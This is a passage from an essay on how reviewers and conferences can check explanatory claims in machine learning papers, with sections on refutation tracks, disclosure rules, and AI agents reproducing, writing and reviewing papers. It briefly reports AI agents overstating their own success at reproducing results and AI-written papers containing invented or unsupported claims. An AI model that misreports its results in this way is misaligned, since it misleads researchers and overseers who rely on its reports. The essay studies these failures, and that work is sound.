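A reviewer can start by looking in the abstract and conclusions for a sentence that says why or how the result happens. If there isn't one, there is no explanation to check. Shazeer's paper on gated networks would pass at this point, since he credited divine benevolence. If there is one, the reviewer should see whether the main conclusion survives without it, and then go through these questions, which start with the ones that need only reading:

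| Question | Response if the paper fails |
|---|---|
| Does any experiment test the explanation, as well as the result it explains? | Reword: call the explanation a guess, including in the abstract |
| Is the verb no stronger than the experiment allows? | Reword: use a weaker verb |
| Do the paper's own results agree with the explanation? | Reject the explanation, and any conclusion that depends on it |
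| Would the score stay the same if the behaviour did? | Run one experiment: recompute the result with another measure |
| Does the effect exceed a null baseline or matched control? | Run that control if it is missing, and reject the explanation if the control does as well |
| Do the results rule out the most obvious rival explanation? | Run the cheapest distinguishing test, or reword if it costs too much |

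An untested explanation is rarely a good reason to reject a sound result. The batch normalisation paper, for instance, needed only a more careful title and abstract. Rejection is fair when the evidence contradicts the conclusion, or when the conclusion depends on an explanation that the authors will neither test nor state more tentatively.

A request for an experiment should say what to run and how the result would change the reviewer's mind. ICML, one of the three main machine learning conferences, already asks reviewers for this: they should number their questions and explain how possible answers would affect their evaluation. Take the imaginary paper whose probe identified 88% of complaints correctly, and suppose its authors conclude that the layer "computes" whether an email is a complaint. A reviewer could write:

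> 1. Please train the same probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights. If these probes average close to 50% accuracy, I will accept that training put the information in this layer. If they average above 80%, please drop that claim. In either case, "computes" should become "can be decoded from", because a probe does not show that the model uses the information.

A reviewer who wants more evidence for a mechanism should name a specific experiment, because "Please provide more evidence for the mechanism" would leave the authors guessing. The experiment also has to be small. ICLR tells reviewers that new experiments should be limited in scope and should help validate results already in the submission, and ICML's discussion between authors and reviewers lasted two weeks in 2026. If the only good test would take nine weeks, the reviewer should ask the authors to reword the explanation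 instead.

### What the main conferences require

All three conferences have rules about claims and evidence, but none asks reviewers separately whether an explanation is right. ICML comes closest, with 2026 instructions that suggest "checking whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments". Its reviewers also give each paper a soundness score from 1 to 4 that covers, among other things, whether evidence supports the central claims. The 2025 form had a separate heading for claims and evidence. Folding it into a broader score could make reviewers more likely to overlook an untested explanation in a paper whose experiments are otherwise good.

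NeurIPS, the third conference, makes authors complete a checklist. Under the 2026 version, claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results, including how far they can be expected to generalise. The 2022 version has the same rule, and lets authors mention goals they haven't reached if they make that clear. An author could treat a postponed explanation the same way, as an idea that motivated the work but that the paper doesn't establish.

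ICLR's reviewers have to answer "Does the paper support the claims?" before recommending acceptance or rejection. In one of ICLR's sample reviews, the reviewer singles out a paper's claim that its method finds a better internal representation and replies, "The results do not show this." In its 2027 policies, ICLR describes a correct paper as one whose main claims come with convincing evidence, but acknowledges that verifying this can take a huge amount of work.

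Rules like these haven't solved the problem. The NeurIPS rule is at least four years old, yet roughly half the claims that Joshi and colleagues examined in a pilot study went beyond the evidence for them.

### A conference track for refutations

When reviewers miss a mistake, conferences have few ways to correct it later. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that conferences review and publish criticism of earlier papers, and give it the same prestige as other work. They preferred "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible even when the paper's account of it is misleading.

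One of their examples concerns networks trained to keep track of their own position. Several prominent papers reported that these networks naturally develop units resembling those in the mammalian brain. In earlier work, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the units resulted from the researchers' design choices. Repeating the original experiments would have produced the same units again.

Critics mostly use blogs and social media, where nobody reviews what they write. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but never wrote a paper about it because he thought the field wouldn't value one. Formal criticism can also get little attention. A published reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as the original.

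One reasonable objection is that the track would need more reviewers. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say there are too few qualified reviewers. They point out that critics could spend as long as they needed on a paper, whereas reviewers have only weeks. The extra time would help critics find mistakes, but somebody would still have to judge whether the critics were right. A track that rewards refutations could also encourage unfair attacks on famous papers. Schaeffer and colleagues would give the criticised authors an important part in the review, which offers some protection but also gives influence to people with an interest in the outcome. Their evidence is largely anecdotal, as they admit, and several of their examples are their own refutations. They suggest a pilot, which seems the right way to begin.

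None of the three conferences appears to have adopted the proposal, and their 2026 reviewing guidance describes no such track. The closest equivalent is the "Negative Results" category in the NeurIPS main track (NeurIPS, 2026). Papers in this category must analyse why the result is negative, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict a popular belief, but they may leave the remedy to future work. The experiments against internal covariate shift would probably have qualified, but a correct refutation of a little-known paper's explanation would not.

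### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues want checking to continue for as long as people use a result. They describe two reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how the same kind of network combines elements of a mathematical group. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post comments, failed replications and follow-up experiments too small for a paper. It would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would warn people following the claims that rely on it.

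One illustrative scheme grades circuits from A to E on minimality, which means having no parts they could do without. Each circuit gets a score between 0 and 1, based on evidence such as how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection, and the grade thresholds run from 0.95 down to 0.60. A high grade would be only weak evidence that a circuit is the right one, since several different circuits in one network could each earn an A.

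Their broader checklist for circuit claims includes evidence that the circuit is necessary and sufficient, tests on new data, null baselines and repetition with different random seeds. It also covers methods that find a circuit by repeatedly removing the least useful part. When two parts tie for least useful, the choice of which to remove can change the final circuit, so researchers should try both options.

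To automate the checklist, Lan and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing a language model to mark an item as failed unless the written explanation gives clear evidence for it. They report one trial, on a toy description of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. The description passed eight items and failed those on random seeds and ties. Nobody has measured the checker's accuracy, and because it reads only the text, it can't verify that the described experiments were run.

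The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on researchers taking part. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They anticipate the objection that the field is too young for standards, and reply that the standards should be minimal and easy to revise.

### Stating assumptions before publication

The disclosure rule proposed by Lin and Liu needs no platform, because it puts the work on authors. A paper would have to:

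1. state in its abstract whether it claims causation or only association;
2. name the strategy for identifying the cause;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each main assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

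"Interpretability in the Wild", which described the indirect-object circuit, would have had to state its assumptions about other routes to the answer. Reviewers could then have asked about those routes before publication. Instead, other researchers raised the problem afterwards.

The rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid it by describing their results more modestly, which would be a good outcome. A bigger weakness is that authors can list only the assumptions they have thought of, and the fourth requirement lets them name a possible refutation without looking for it. Lin and Liu also recognise that the section could become boilerplate.

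Disclosure is the better place to start, because a conference could add it to an existing checklist. Continuous review would still help find the assumptions that authors miss. A published list would make this review easier by giving later critics specific assumptions to test.

### Can AI agents reproduce papers?

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents reproduce the central results of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. It set one target for each paper in advance, usually from the experiment that took the fewest resources to run while still supporting the main claim. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a collection of satellite images. The agents received the paper, any materials its authors had released, and ample computing time.

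| What was available | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote the method itself without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file or model. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing time, so lack of time was seldom the problem. Another 76 attempts followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, random variation or the paper was responsible, because no person tried to reproduce the results on the same machines.

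The agents' own reports of success were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the language model that audited the attempts found only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the auditor found 27. The auditor agreed fairly well with human graders.

These rates don't show what the best AI systems can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Recent models have nearly solved an older test in which they only have to rerun code known to work. But a perfect score on *RECLAIM* would only mean that an agent had reproduced the reported numbers. An agent could reproduce the faster training from batch normalisation exactly without learning why it happens. Agents like these cost about $12 an attempt, and might be more useful for running the one experiment that a reviewer has named.

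### Explanations in papers written by AI

AI systems also write papers, and their explanations can diverge from what they tested. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own system, XCIENTIST, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. The system planned to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding a correction to its predictions, but its first version replaced the model altogether, so the score could not show whether the correction helped. Later versions restored the model and added a filter meant to stop the correction from duplicating information the model already captured. When the system removed the filter in an ablation, the forecasting error changed by only 0.0019, so it tried a different idea. The final version improved on the original model by 0.032. Without the ablation, a reader might have credited the filter with gains that came from elsewhere.

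Wang, Li and colleagues then audited XCIENTIST and three other AI research systems on three tasks. For the other systems, 58 of 171 conclusions from experiments failed the audit, compared with 8 of 137 for XCIENTIST. Only six of the 58 clearly conflicted with the evidence, and the other 52 lacked the records needed to decide. The researchers searched further for evidence on 172 undecided claims of all kinds from those three systems, and found support for 113 and a mismatch in 34. The audit therefore mostly measured record-keeping. The researchers had also built XCIENTIST themselves. The audit counted all experimental conclusions together, so it doesn't show how many explanations were unsupported.

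Human reviewers have found more serious problems. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a study of 45 papers written by six AI systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of the papers, but human reviewers reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

ICLR warns that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them. For 2027, it limits each author to 20 submissions, and new authors to one if nobody on the paper is qualified to review. These limits protect reviewers' time, but they don't make any particular explanation easier to check.

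### AI systems as reviewers

Reviewing an explanation requires thinking of missing experiments, and AI systems can do some of this. In an informal test in August 2026, researchers showed seven language models only the main finding from each of four AI safety papers and asked them to propose up to 64 further experiments. Another model judged whether the proposals matched the hidden experiments. For one paper, the models together proposed all eight hidden experiments, but for another they proposed only two of seven. Most of the models had particular trouble proposing experiments on why an effect occurs.

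Another researcher pointed out that the test had wrongly identified two models as having memorised a paper that came out after their training data ended. The organisers accepted this and ran a new check. The researcher thought the error alone didn't invalidate the results, and was more concerned about the small number of papers and samples, and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. A model may also get no credit for proposing a good test that the authors never ran, so a low score doesn't show that its suggestions were bad.

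Conference rules limit how reviewers can use language models. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, by someone who oversaw reviews, describes two policies that applied to different papers. One banned language models from reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. NeurIPS banned them in its track for evaluations and datasets while trying out approved AI support in its main track, and ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use. A reviewer who used Lan and colleagues' checker on a submission would probably have broken the rules under either ICML policy. Authors were free to use AI tools, so they could have run the same check on their own drafts.
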